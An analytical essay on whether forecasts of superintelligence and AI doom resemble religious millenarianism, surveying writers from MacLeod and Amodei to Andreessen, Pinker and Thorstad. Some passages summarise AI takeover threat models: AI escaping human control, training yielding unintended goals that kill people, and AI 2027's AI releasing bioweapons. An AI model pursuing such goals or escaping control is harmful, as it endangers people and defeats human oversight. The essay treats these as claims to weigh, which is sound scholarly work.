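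Epoch AI found a similar link between long-term and near-term predictions. In its 2025 forecasting survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on AI tests than people who expected it later. They risked being proved wrong by test results within a year. The link is loose, though, since two people can predict the same test scores and disagree about whether such tests have much to do with general intelligence.

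Heaven wrote in October 2025, when the best-known dates were moving later, and he could fairly ask whether the believers would ever accept that they were wrong. They have not yet had to, because the evidence of 2026 mostly favoured them. AI forecasters have so far had to explain only progress that was faster or slower than they expected, whereas Miller's followers had to explain a day on which nothing happened. The November forecast brings a harder test closer. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace a company's researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, those who made the forecast will have been wrong about something they thought more likely than not.

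## How have writers on AI answered the comparison?

The best-known form of the comparison began as a joke in a novel. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) describes the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a later novel named after the phrase, calls MacLeod's line "clearly dismissive and ironic". By 2008 people were saying "the rapture of the nerds", and Stross credited MacLeod with it in remarks that Canavan (2008) quotes. Stross was complaining about novelists who used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything", not about Vernor Vinge's idea itself.

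Others turned the joke into an argument. In First Things (2011), the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture", since people expect both at a specific moment and believe in both on faith. The comparison of timing is weak, because many Christians who expect the Rapture refuse to date it, and many people who expect superintelligence give a range of years. The charge of faith is harder to dismiss, and defenders of the singularity have spent more effort answering it.

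### The opposite of religion

A writer who uses the name Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the comparison a smear. The writer argues that religious people trust supernatural powers, whereas people who expect the singularity trust human skill, which makes their belief "the opposite of religion". The writer adds that a technological utopia might be as pleasant as heaven without being a religious idea, just as a car can be fast like a cheetah without being a cheetah, and a surgeon can transplant a heart without working a miracle.

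That is a good answer to anyone who thinks every large promise is religious, but it is weaker against the comparison with millenarianism, because in an intelligence explosion machines would soon take over from human skill. Singularity Utopia also expects people to live forever, visit any planet and make any product at home for free, and says that humans "will supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers".

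Some believers also behaved like missionaries. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked members to message friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month, so that greater awareness would bring the singularity sooner. People recruit for true claims as well as false ones, but the 20:45 deadline was symbolic, matching the year in the group's name.

Steven Kaas rejected the comparison in his title, "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", and people on rationalist forums have listed the differences. Believers in the Rapture rely on revelation and are certain, while people who expect superintelligence argue in public and admit doubt. The methods do differ, but not all singularitarians admit doubt, and many have treated the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable unless some catastrophe comes first.

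Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a less defensive answer in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult". He argued that any group with an unusual goal, however worthy, will drift towards cultish behaviour because its members, being human, side with insiders, admire their leaders too much and grow impatient with doubters. He compared resisting this drift to running an air conditioner, which keeps a house cooler than the street only while it is on. He also thought it a mistake to ask simply whether or not a group is a cult, which he likened to sorting engines into perfect and wasteful ones instead of measuring how much each one wastes.

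On this view, finding a good deal of cultishness among people who worry about AI shows nothing about whether AI is dangerous. But Yudkowsky's argument does not show that his own community kept up the effort needed to resist cultishness. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, finds rationalism admirable in many ways and credits it with some of the most exciting thinkers of the past decade, but adds that people who push too hard on rationality end up with its opposites, such as fantasy. Leslie was writing in response to the Zizians, a small breakaway group that the authorities have linked to several killings.

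### Religious transhumanists

Some transhumanists do not find the comparison insulting. A writer in *H+ Magazine* declared that the singularity "is NOT a Religion!" and warned that religious language would stop people from taking it seriously. Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the singularity is not a religion in itself, but sees no reason to avoid religious language. Such language may put off people who do not take religion seriously, but for those who do, "there is nothing more motivating".

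Cannon distinguishes blind faith, the belief that everything will turn out well whatever people do, from practical faith, the trust that people can bring about a good outcome if they work to reduce the risks. Practical faith, in Cannon's account, should reflect both how little people know and how much they can change. Cannon considers it better than blind faith but no less religious. In the terms used for older movements, it is close to progressive millennialism.

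Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, takes Kurzweil's success as evidence that religion is changing rather than dying. Cannon points out that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became a widely recognised thinker only after he began to write about spiritual machines and to use the word "God". That order of events suggests the religious language helped, but Kurzweil's readers were also watching computers improve at about the rate he had predicted, which would have won him attention whatever he called his books.

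James Hughes, the sociologist who traced the movement's ancestry back beyond Christianity, is more cautious in his 2008 book chapter "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats". He thinks millennial impulses are too common to eliminate and do some good by making people care about distant dangers and possibilities. But they also distort judgement. Optimists come to think that paradise is guaranteed, pessimists that nothing can be done, and activists that they alone can save the world. Hughes advises people to look for these distortions in their own thinking and correct for them.

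Hughes asks more of believers than Cannon does, since he treats the resemblance as a reason for them to check their own thinking. But he offers no way to measure when a hope has become a distortion, so believers can easily accept his advice, and it is hard to show that they have failed to follow it.

### Amodei's two warnings

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has twice told people in his industry to stop talking like religious believers. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay unrelated to Becker's chapter of the same name. He complained that many people who speak about AI, including heads of companies, seem to think it is their mission to bring about the new world, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He considered it dangerous to think of companies as shaping the world by themselves and to see practical goals in "essentially religious terms".

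The same essay contains some of the largest promises any head of an AI company has made. Amodei thought what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working much faster than a person. He expected these systems to achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years. That progress would defeat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

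Amodei explained that he expected no more than this because research needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow and experiments take time to run, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow everyone down. He therefore predicted that biology would speed up about tenfold and rejected the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days.

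A reader can dispute these steps one by one, which is not possible with a prophecy. The lifespan forecast is the easiest to dispute. Amodei pointed out that life expectancy almost doubled during the twentieth century and suggested that it could double again. But much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and children, and that gain can't be repeated. For people to live to 150, doctors would have to slow ageing itself.

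Amodei's essay falls between Altman and Kurzweil on the checklist's seven questions. It promises benefits for everyone, on earth, within about a decade of the AI's arrival. These benefits would greatly ease the limits of human life without ending them. The systems would have superhuman abilities, but people would direct them. Amodei's warning changed the tone of the promises more than their size.

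He gave the second warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which is about the dangers of AI. He attacked "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He said that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention. He said these people used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

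Amodei himself feared that AI systems could escape human control, that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and that governments could use it to establish a lasting tyranny. He thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Gilman notes that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Amodei also called the coming years "a rite of passage" for the species, a phrase that anthropologists first used for religious ceremonies.

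Amodei makes predictions like those of the prophets he objects to, but it would be a little unfair to equate him with them, because the way a person holds a belief is part of what makes it millenarian. Unlike the medieval sects that Cohn described, he puts the chances of success at 75 per cent, and he asks his readers to admit that the dangers may never appear. Still, he runs a company that needs investors and public trust, and moderate language helps with both. Gilman is unpersuaded and lists him among the executives who cast themselves as prophets.

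### Protopia and normal technology

Other writers accept that AI matters but do not expect a final state, good or bad. Kevin Kelly told Gilman that "there is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". He finds it "kind of silly" to claim that AI will either make everyone immortal or kill everyone. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects the world to get slightly better, unevenly, with new problems at every step. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

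Kelly is a Christian who had a conversion experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning, so he does not reject the comparison out of hostility to religion. He keeps his religious hopes separate from his predictions about machines, which is roughly what Voegelin wanted. But "protopia" describes an attitude better than it describes a mechanism. Most new technologies have brought mixed results, which is a fair reason to expect mixed results again, but we can't tell from that whether a machine that improves itself would be an exception.

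In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They object that both utopians and doomsayers treat AI as if it were a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. The last stages are slow. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers to use many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor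 expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly still where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals.

If they are right, AI does not meet the checklist's criteria of suddenness and outside power, and the comparison with millenarianism applies only to some people's hopes. The AI 2027 scenario's mixed record partly supports them, since its predictions about technology have been more accurate than its predictions about society.

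Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research itself. They rely on human institutions to set the pace of change, but institutions do this less at AI companies than in the rest of the economy. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and patients before it adopts a new system, while an AI company can use its own model the day it is ready. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns this case. Still, faster research inside one company would not remove the delays everywhere else.

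### Andreessen's cult charge

For years critics had aimed the comparison mainly at people who hoped for the singularity, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it against people who fear AI. His essay came out on 6 June 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should agree internationally to shut down large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement.

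Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divides people who want restrictions on AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, while the Bootleggers expect to profit from rules that keep out competitors. He says many of the Baptists belong to a cult with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", and supports this by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with his own explanations in brackets.

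| Part of the definition | Andreessen's explanation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A "coming fundamental transformation of society" | The arrival of AI | Well, though the companies building AI expect the same |
| "Only dramatic events" can change the world | Bans on AI, and strikes on data centres | Badly, because these events are supposed to prevent the change |
| A devout group brings about the change or survives it | None | Badly, since an AI that killed everyone would not spare the devout |
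| A "new, purified world" follows | Bans on AI | Badly, because this is the present world without one technology |
| The believers receive a reward | People admit that they were right | Weakly, since anyone who wins an argument gets this |

Only the first part of the definition easily fits the people Andreessen describes. They want dramatic measures to preserve the old world, whereas in the definition a dramatic event sweeps it away.

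He makes a better point when he asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" That is a fair question to put to anyone who predicts a catastrophe, and he complains that the usual answer is only that nobody can prove it won't happen. His own case for safety, however, is mostly assertion. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Being alive may not matter much, because a system could do harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting anything. AI agents now pursue the goals people give them through software tasks that would take a person a day.

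The literary scholar Alan Jacobs wrote replies in the margin of Andreessen's essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he points out that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" at people does not answer the question of whether it will. He also notes that Andreessen contradicts himself by treating AI as a program like any other when answering the fears, then promising every child an AI tutor that offers "the machine version of infinite love" when describing the benefits.

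Andreessen's hopes drew the same insult he had used against his opponents. When his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared that October, World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen’s i have a demand speech* described him as the high priest of a "Nerd Rapture". The label fits him little better than it fits his opponents, because he insists that people will own and control AI.

### One pattern for hope and fear

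In 2026 several critics applied the comparison to both sides. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026), a Washington Post essay, likens the industry to a "burned-over district", the old name for the part of New York State where revivals and new sects flourished in the early nineteenth century. Shullenberger writes that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence" and compete like splinter sects. He attributes this to the industry's shift from a concern with means to a concern with ultimate ends.

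His best example is Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". That is a claim about the purpose of existence, which no engineering argument could support. Yudkowsky later turned against AI, after inspiring many of the people who now build it. The evidence is weaker for the founders of AI companies, because rivalry and large ambitions are common in business.

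Gilman wrote a month later, in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Two colleagues publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company. Gilman thinks that people who expect abundance and people who expect extinction reason about history in the same way, with a small group of initiates on each side believing it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgment.

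The word "judgment" does not suit the fear of AI, because a judgment separates the good from the wicked and an extinction would not. Most people who voice this fear also do not speak with a prophet's certainty. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10 per cent "within the next decade". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would kill or enslave people, or disrupt their lives through something like a major war. Gilman suspects that Hubinger's number came from nowhere. That may be true, but the estimate still leaves a large chance that AI will not kill everyone.

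Wennerberg is willing to believe these warnings are sincere but is puzzled that they do not sound like the usual preaching of doom. Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if it were a curious fact about his office, and Shlegeris added dry qualifications. The technology critic Paris Marx thinks talk of apocalypse serves to advertise the companies' products, but that does not explain why researchers like Coxon resign.

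Critics can also make the two sides look more religious by merging them. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* tells a story in which the faithful upload their minds and live forever while those left behind suffer a "robot apocalypse". The story closely resembles the Rapture, but hardly anyone believes all of it. Kurzweil expects the uploading, while Yudkowsky expects the catastrophe and thinks it would kill everyone.

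### A different ancestor

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies the history of industry, argues in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) that fear of AI belongs with a series of predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. He says millenarian movements had similar psychological effects on their members, but differed in expecting Christ to bring a permanent utopia.

He looked for popular fears of this kind during the Industrial Revolution and found none. Even in the 1860s, when some British intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, the public paid little attention. After the First World War, writers and politicians began to say that the next war would end civilisation, and Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that air power would be the main cause. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then a nuclear winter. In the 1960s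 and 1970s they also feared overpopulation, pollution and the exhaustion of raw materials.

Landau-Taylor thinks each of these fears developed in much the same way. Careful thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle. Some of them then describe, with plenty of caveats, how it could happen within a decade or two, and journalists and activists leave out the caveats. People wait twenty or thirty years and lose interest. He finds the same gap in the case for AI doom, between the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone and the claim that one will exist soon.

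This history fits the fear of AI better than Andreessen's definition does, since it does not require anyone to look forward to the event. But it treats some of its examples too hastily. Bombers did destroy cities, and the air and rivers of rich countries became cleaner largely because governments forced factories to install filters. AI has not followed his timetable closely either. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that the public had stopped discussing the end of the world only a few years after the subject became popular. By September, Coxon's resignation had revived the discussion.

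Landau-Taylor also notes that Yudkowsky refuses to give dates for superintelligence and disapproves of those who do. Because Yudkowsky sets no date, he can't be proved wrong when one passes, as prophets often are.

### Replies from those who fear AI

Yudkowsky leaves out the date because he thinks it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but easy to predict the result of building it with anything like present methods. He and Nate Soares, who leads the research institute Yudkowsky founded, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the example of an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will go, but anyone can say that the ice will melt.

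Their argument is technical and does not depend on wickedness or destiny. Developers do not write an AI's goals directly. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and it may end up with aims nobody intended. A much more capable system with such aims would use the world's resources for them, and people would die as a side effect. Many researchers reject at least one of these steps. The comparison with ice is the weakest part because, unlike melting ice, a superintelligence has never been observed.

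Yudkowsky and Soares also answer Landau-Taylor's list with the example of nuclear war, which many well-informed people in the 1950s expected with good reason. It did not happen, partly because governments understood the danger and worked to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that halts the development of superintelligence, and they think people can still choose this, whereas followers of a prophecy usually have no such choice.

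Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, responded to the argument from past mistakes in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024). He had met people who argued that because rulers and moralists once feared coffee, fear of AI must be equally foolish. Alexander answered that such a story proves only that people can be wrong about a danger, which no one denies. Someone else could tell a story about a warning that came true.

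In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander was arguing with Steven Pinker, a psychologist who accepts that AI has real dangers. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) says that "doomerism may be counterproductive". His main objection is that the doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes "perfect omniscience". He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This objection rules out an all-knowing machine, which would closely resemble God.

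In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his argument does not require omniscience. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later systems will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

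Alexander then goes through Pinker's own record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's elementary mistakes in arithmetic, and the next model did. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander can argue from these failed predictions without contradicting his coffee essay, because a seventeenth-century king's opinion of coffee has no bearing on AI, whereas Pinker's forecasts came from the theory of intelligence he still defends. Their failure counts against that theory, but it does not show that a very intelligent machine would kill anyone. Pinker's point about experiments also still stands, since Amodei gives the same reason for expecting biology to speed up only tenfold.

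In November, Pinker (2026) answered in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting the end of AI 2027, in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction through AI between one in five and one in three. The passage is lurid, but its authors presented it as one way events might go, and a detailed story is always less likely than the general outcome it illustrates.

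### Wanting the event stopped

Millenarians long for the event they predict, even if they dread the disasters that come before it, whereas people who campaign against superintelligence want to prevent the event they predict. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan, a historian at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also distinguishes apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs and history turns out to have had a point, from extinction, after which the universe carries on with nobody left to care about good or evil. Moynihan regards extinction in this sense as a modern idea.

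However, reluctance alone does not prove that a belief is modern. Moynihan finds an old division among Christians between those who wanted to hurry towards perfection and those who were wary of it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". Tertullian had earlier written that Christians prayed for the end of the world to be delayed. The avertive apocalypticism of Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers, who prayed to hold off a nuclear war, is closer to today's campaigns. But Prophet and Tertullian believed in a divine plan that would end well, whereas a campaigner who fears extinction need not believe in any plan.

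Some people who want AI stopped also place great hope in it. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky believes that AI would either exterminate humanity, if its goals were wrong, or create a permanent utopia, if they were exactly right. Moynihan notices similar expectations among others who work on AI safety, who imagine that an AI that shared human values would answer every question, end disagreement and help fill the universe with conscious life. He compares this to the old Christian hope for a thousand years of happiness after history ends.

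Even AI 2027 mixes salvation with destruction. In the ending that Pinker mocks, the AI first gives people cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a stable peace. The golden age comes before the catastrophe, the reverse of the usual order. The resurrection of the dead also appears in the passage that Wennerberg quotes, where robots scan dead people's brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". AI 2027 offers this as a guess about what an indifferent machine might do, and nobody in the story has any reason to look forward to it.

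Wanting to stop AI does not settle whether a person fits the millenarian pattern. It also matters what she wants afterwards. If she wants to delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely, because she expects it to abolish death and poverty, she still holds a millenarian hope. Moynihan thinks such hopes distort judgement by making everything seem to depend on one decision, and he admits that he overreached in this way at the end of a book about extinction. He would prefer people to make the world "survivable rather than solved". A protester who wants only that, and who would be content if superintelligence never arrived and her children grew up with the ordinary troubles of life, has no more in common with the followers of William Miller than a campaigner against nuclear weapons has.

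## Does the resemblance count against the forecasts?

People who expect AI to remake the world may sound like William Miller's followers and still be right. Critics who think the likeness makes them probably wrong rely on an argument of this form:

1. Nearly all past announcements of an imminent, total transformation were false.
2. Forecasts of transformative AI are announcements of that kind.
3. Therefore, forecasts of transformative AI are probably false.

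The argument works even if the hope did not descend from Christianity and nobody is thinking wishfully. But it requires a reference class, the group of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay, argues that anyone who predicts the end times must show how the prediction differs from all the failed ones, and why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test. All 17 climate models they published between 1970 and 2000 correctly projected warming, and ten came close to the measured rate. AI researchers fail it, in the author's view, because of a long run of disappointments, including Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which cost 850 million dollars and ended in 1992 with little to show for it. The author still considers AI a real danger, but ranks it below climate change.

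The test is fair, but AI forecasters do better on it now than they used to. Researchers in the 2020s underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so although people have forecast AI badly, they have not always predicted advances too early.

The undergraduate also makes a point that weakens the first premise. Nobody would be alive to remember a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people remember must have failed, whether these predictions are usually foolish or often nearly right. The same isn't true of predictions of a golden age, because people living in one could see that the prediction was right. The record of failure is therefore stronger evidence against the golden age Kurzweil hopes for than against the extinction Yudkowsky fears.

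### Choosing the reference class

Commenters on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued over the second premise. The post groups concern about AI with a class of claims that are rarely correct: that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon", and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and perish if they don't.

One commenter answered with warnings that would have sounded just as wild. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in ten years and perhaps in a hundred. In January 2020, a doctor wants to lock down a whole province because of a few cases of a new disease. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec court about strangers in giant boats, and some priests take them for a returning god. Historians doubt that anyone mistook them for a god, but the conquest happened. If the priests had always been wrong, ignoring their prophecies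 would have been a sound rule, but a ruler who applied it to the scout's report would have dismissed a real threat.

The post's author replied that these examples belong to a wider class, and that the post was meant to show how messianic the claim sounds, not to talk anyone out of it. Another reader could think of many real cases of sudden disaster but hardly any in which the right preparations brought heaven on earth.

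The answer changes with the class.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies of a divine kingdom | All of those now due have failed. | The forecasts are almost certainly false. |
| Agriculture and industrialisation | Both remade human life, one over thousands of years and the other over generations. | Another such change is possible, but it would be rare and perhaps slow. |
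| Flight and nuclear weapons | Both arrived within a few years of experts' doubting them. | Expert doubt is weak evidence against the forecasts. |
| Gene therapy and molecular assemblers | Gene therapy came late and helped fewer people than promised, and nobody has built an assembler. | Expect less than the forecasts promise, and later. |

None of these classes is neutral. Agriculture and industrialisation show that the world can change completely, but hardly anyone predicted them, so they don't show that people can see such changes coming. Their frequency also depends on where one starts counting. Two such changes in the 3,000 centuries since our species appeared is a rate of less than 0.1 per cent per century, while two in the last 120 centuries is nearly 2 per cent. Flight and nuclear weapons come to mind because they worked, and someone with the opposite view could list perpetual motion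 machines, which didn't.

A commenter on *The AI Messiah* called this exchange "base-rate tennis" and thought people would learn more from the details of AI itself. That is largely right, but some reference classes are better than others, and asking why the earlier predictions failed helps in choosing between them. Miller was wrong because the Book of Daniel contains no information about 1844, so his failure is weak evidence about a forecaster who uses a different method.

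AI forecasters mostly extend technical trends, a method with a mixed record. It worked for Kurzweil's predictions about computers but failed for his predictions about lifespans. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog that he found some of Kurzweil's reasoning wildly optimistic, but that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own and he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. Judging AI forecasts by the record of trend extrapolation makes them uncertain, whereas judging them by the record of prophecies gives them almost no chance of coming true.

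### A worked example

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it shows how much the resemblance could matter. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose someone gives a forecast about AI a 30 per cent chance of being true before noticing that it resembles millenarianism. Suppose also that 90 per cent of false forecasts of great change show the resemblance. The revised chance then depends on *r*, the share of true forecasts that show it too:

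revised chance = (0.3 × r) ÷ (0.3 × r + 0.7 × 0.9)

Out of 100 forecasts, 30 are true and 70 are false, and 63 of the false ones show the resemblance. If *r* is 80 per cent, 24 of the true ones show it too. Then 24 of the 87 forecasts that show the resemblance are true, or about 28 per cent, which is barely below the initial 30 per cent. If *r* is 20 per cent, only 6 true forecasts show it, and the share falls to 6 out of 69, or about 9 per cent.

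Critics and defenders of the forecasts mainly disagree about *r*, which nobody has estimated by counting cases. Defenders can argue that *r* must be high, because any true forecast of machines that outthink people and change everything would sound like prophecy. Critics can argue that it is low, because most inventions that improved life, such as vaccination and the electric motor, did so without ending history.

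H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) suggests that *r* may vary between parts of a forecast. Wells described atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. In the novel, they destroy the great cities, and the survivors set up a peaceful world state. He was right about the weapon but wrong about the peace that would follow. If that is typical, the resemblance counts only a little against a forecast of very capable machines, but much more against a promise that they will end poverty and death.

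Critics can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who chose 30 per cent because so many prophecies have failed has already allowed for the resemblance, and shouldn't lower the figure again for the same reason.

The resemblance matters less as direct evidence builds up. Suppose AI does something that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The 28 per cent estimate would rise to about 79 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate to about 49 per cent. Someone who at first took the resemblance very seriously should then consider the forecast about as likely as not.

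### Is this a special time?

Another version of the argument does not rely on a comparison with prophets. The writer Freddie deBoer objected to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's belief that he is living through the most important period in human history. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes deBoer's reasoning that a lifetime of 100 years is a tiny part of the 300,000 years of human existence, and corrects the share from 0.33 per cent to 0.033 per cent. But the calculation treats every century as equally likely to matter, although farming, writing, industry and computers all appeared in the last 4 per cent of that time.

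William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made a more careful argument in a 2019 essay on whether this is the most influential time in history. Civilisation could last so long that the chance, before considering any evidence, might be only 1 in 100,000. If this were the most influential time, people would certainly see signs of it, but he guessed that they would see such signs in one period out of a hundred even if it were not. The signs therefore raise the chance only to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill argued that someone who seems to be living at the turning point of history should suspect a mistake in the reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

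The philosopher Toby Ord replied that centuries should not all start with the same chance of being the most influential, because early centuries have more opportunity to shape what follows. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous. MacAskill defines influence by how much good a person could do with extra resources, so AI could change the world within a few years even if another time is more influential. His argument bears most directly on the idea that a superintelligence will suddenly settle the whole future.

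In the comments, one reader doubted that people have always thought their own time special, and guessed that most people in the past believed, correctly, that history was standing still or going in circles. Another commenter, probably the researcher Carl Shulman, agreed that the idea of accelerating progress is new and arrived along with real progress, although millenarian cults have often been fairly common. This commenter also noticed that Wikipedia's list of millenarian beliefs contained almost nothing but religious cults, plus the AI intelligence explosion. The argument then depended largely on whether people expect an AI growth boom for the same reasons that cults expect the millennium, or for the reasons that persuade secular scholars.

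This question is better than the reference-class argument because it is about causes. But both answers can be true. A programmer may first become interested in superintelligence because she wants to live forever, and later find good technical reasons to think superintelligence will be built.

### Origins and evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Francis Bacon found in the Book of Daniel a promise that knowledge would increase, and knowledge did increase. Löwith argued that the idea of progress is Christian in origin, and Blumenberg disagreed. Even if Löwith was right, a forecast that relies on the idea of progress could be true.

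A debunking argument makes a more modest claim, that the causes of a belief do not depend on whether it is true. People would hold the belief either way, so the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may match the room's temperature, but its reading is no reason to think so. A successful debunking argument therefore leaves a forecast unsupported but does not show that it is false.

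To debunk AI forecasts by explaining their origin, a critic must show that a religious pattern or a wish caused them, which takes more than pointing out a likeness. The critic must also show that this cause would have produced the same forecasts if AI had made no progress, and that the forecasters have no other good evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* attempts the first step, using Geraci's history of apocalyptic religion to explain why AI researchers keep promising too much. But competition for funding explains this equally well, and it also led gene therapy researchers to promise too much.

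The other steps are harder to establish. Forecasters' ages barely predict the dates they choose, and Kokotajlo has moved his date both earlier and later as the evidence changed.

A commenter on *The AI Messiah* argued that people who work on AI risk reason better than most millenarians because they check their calibration and invite criticism. This claim is weak evidence when it comes from a member of the group, because cult members also think they reason well.

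A more modest debunking argument is that, out of many possible futures, people may notice the one whose story they already know. Someone suggested in another comment under the same post that people might be forcing a real technological trend into a Christian form. They would then picture a single godlike machine and overlook a slower economic change spread over many companies and systems. If this is right, the resemblance gives more reason to doubt a forecast's storyline than to doubt the technological progress behind it.

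Sceptics' views are also open to debunking, since they may have causes that have little to do with what AI can do. Someone may expect AI to fizzle out because the world has always seemed stable, or because predicting great changes invites ridicule.

### Thorstad on the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues, without relying on a religious comparison, that the singularity is unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself fast enough, and for long enough, to become many times more intelligent than people.

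Thorstad's first reason is that a claim of such growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. His second is that good ideas get harder to find. Companies kept the number of components on a chip doubling between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

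The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits, such as heat, the cost of factories and the size of atoms. The fifth is that ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains.

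Thorstad also gives an example of a trend that stopped. For much of the twentieth century the world's population grew at an accelerating rate, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if this continued. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Von Foerster's group based its forecast on an equation and real data, so a forecast can be badly wrong without having religious origins.

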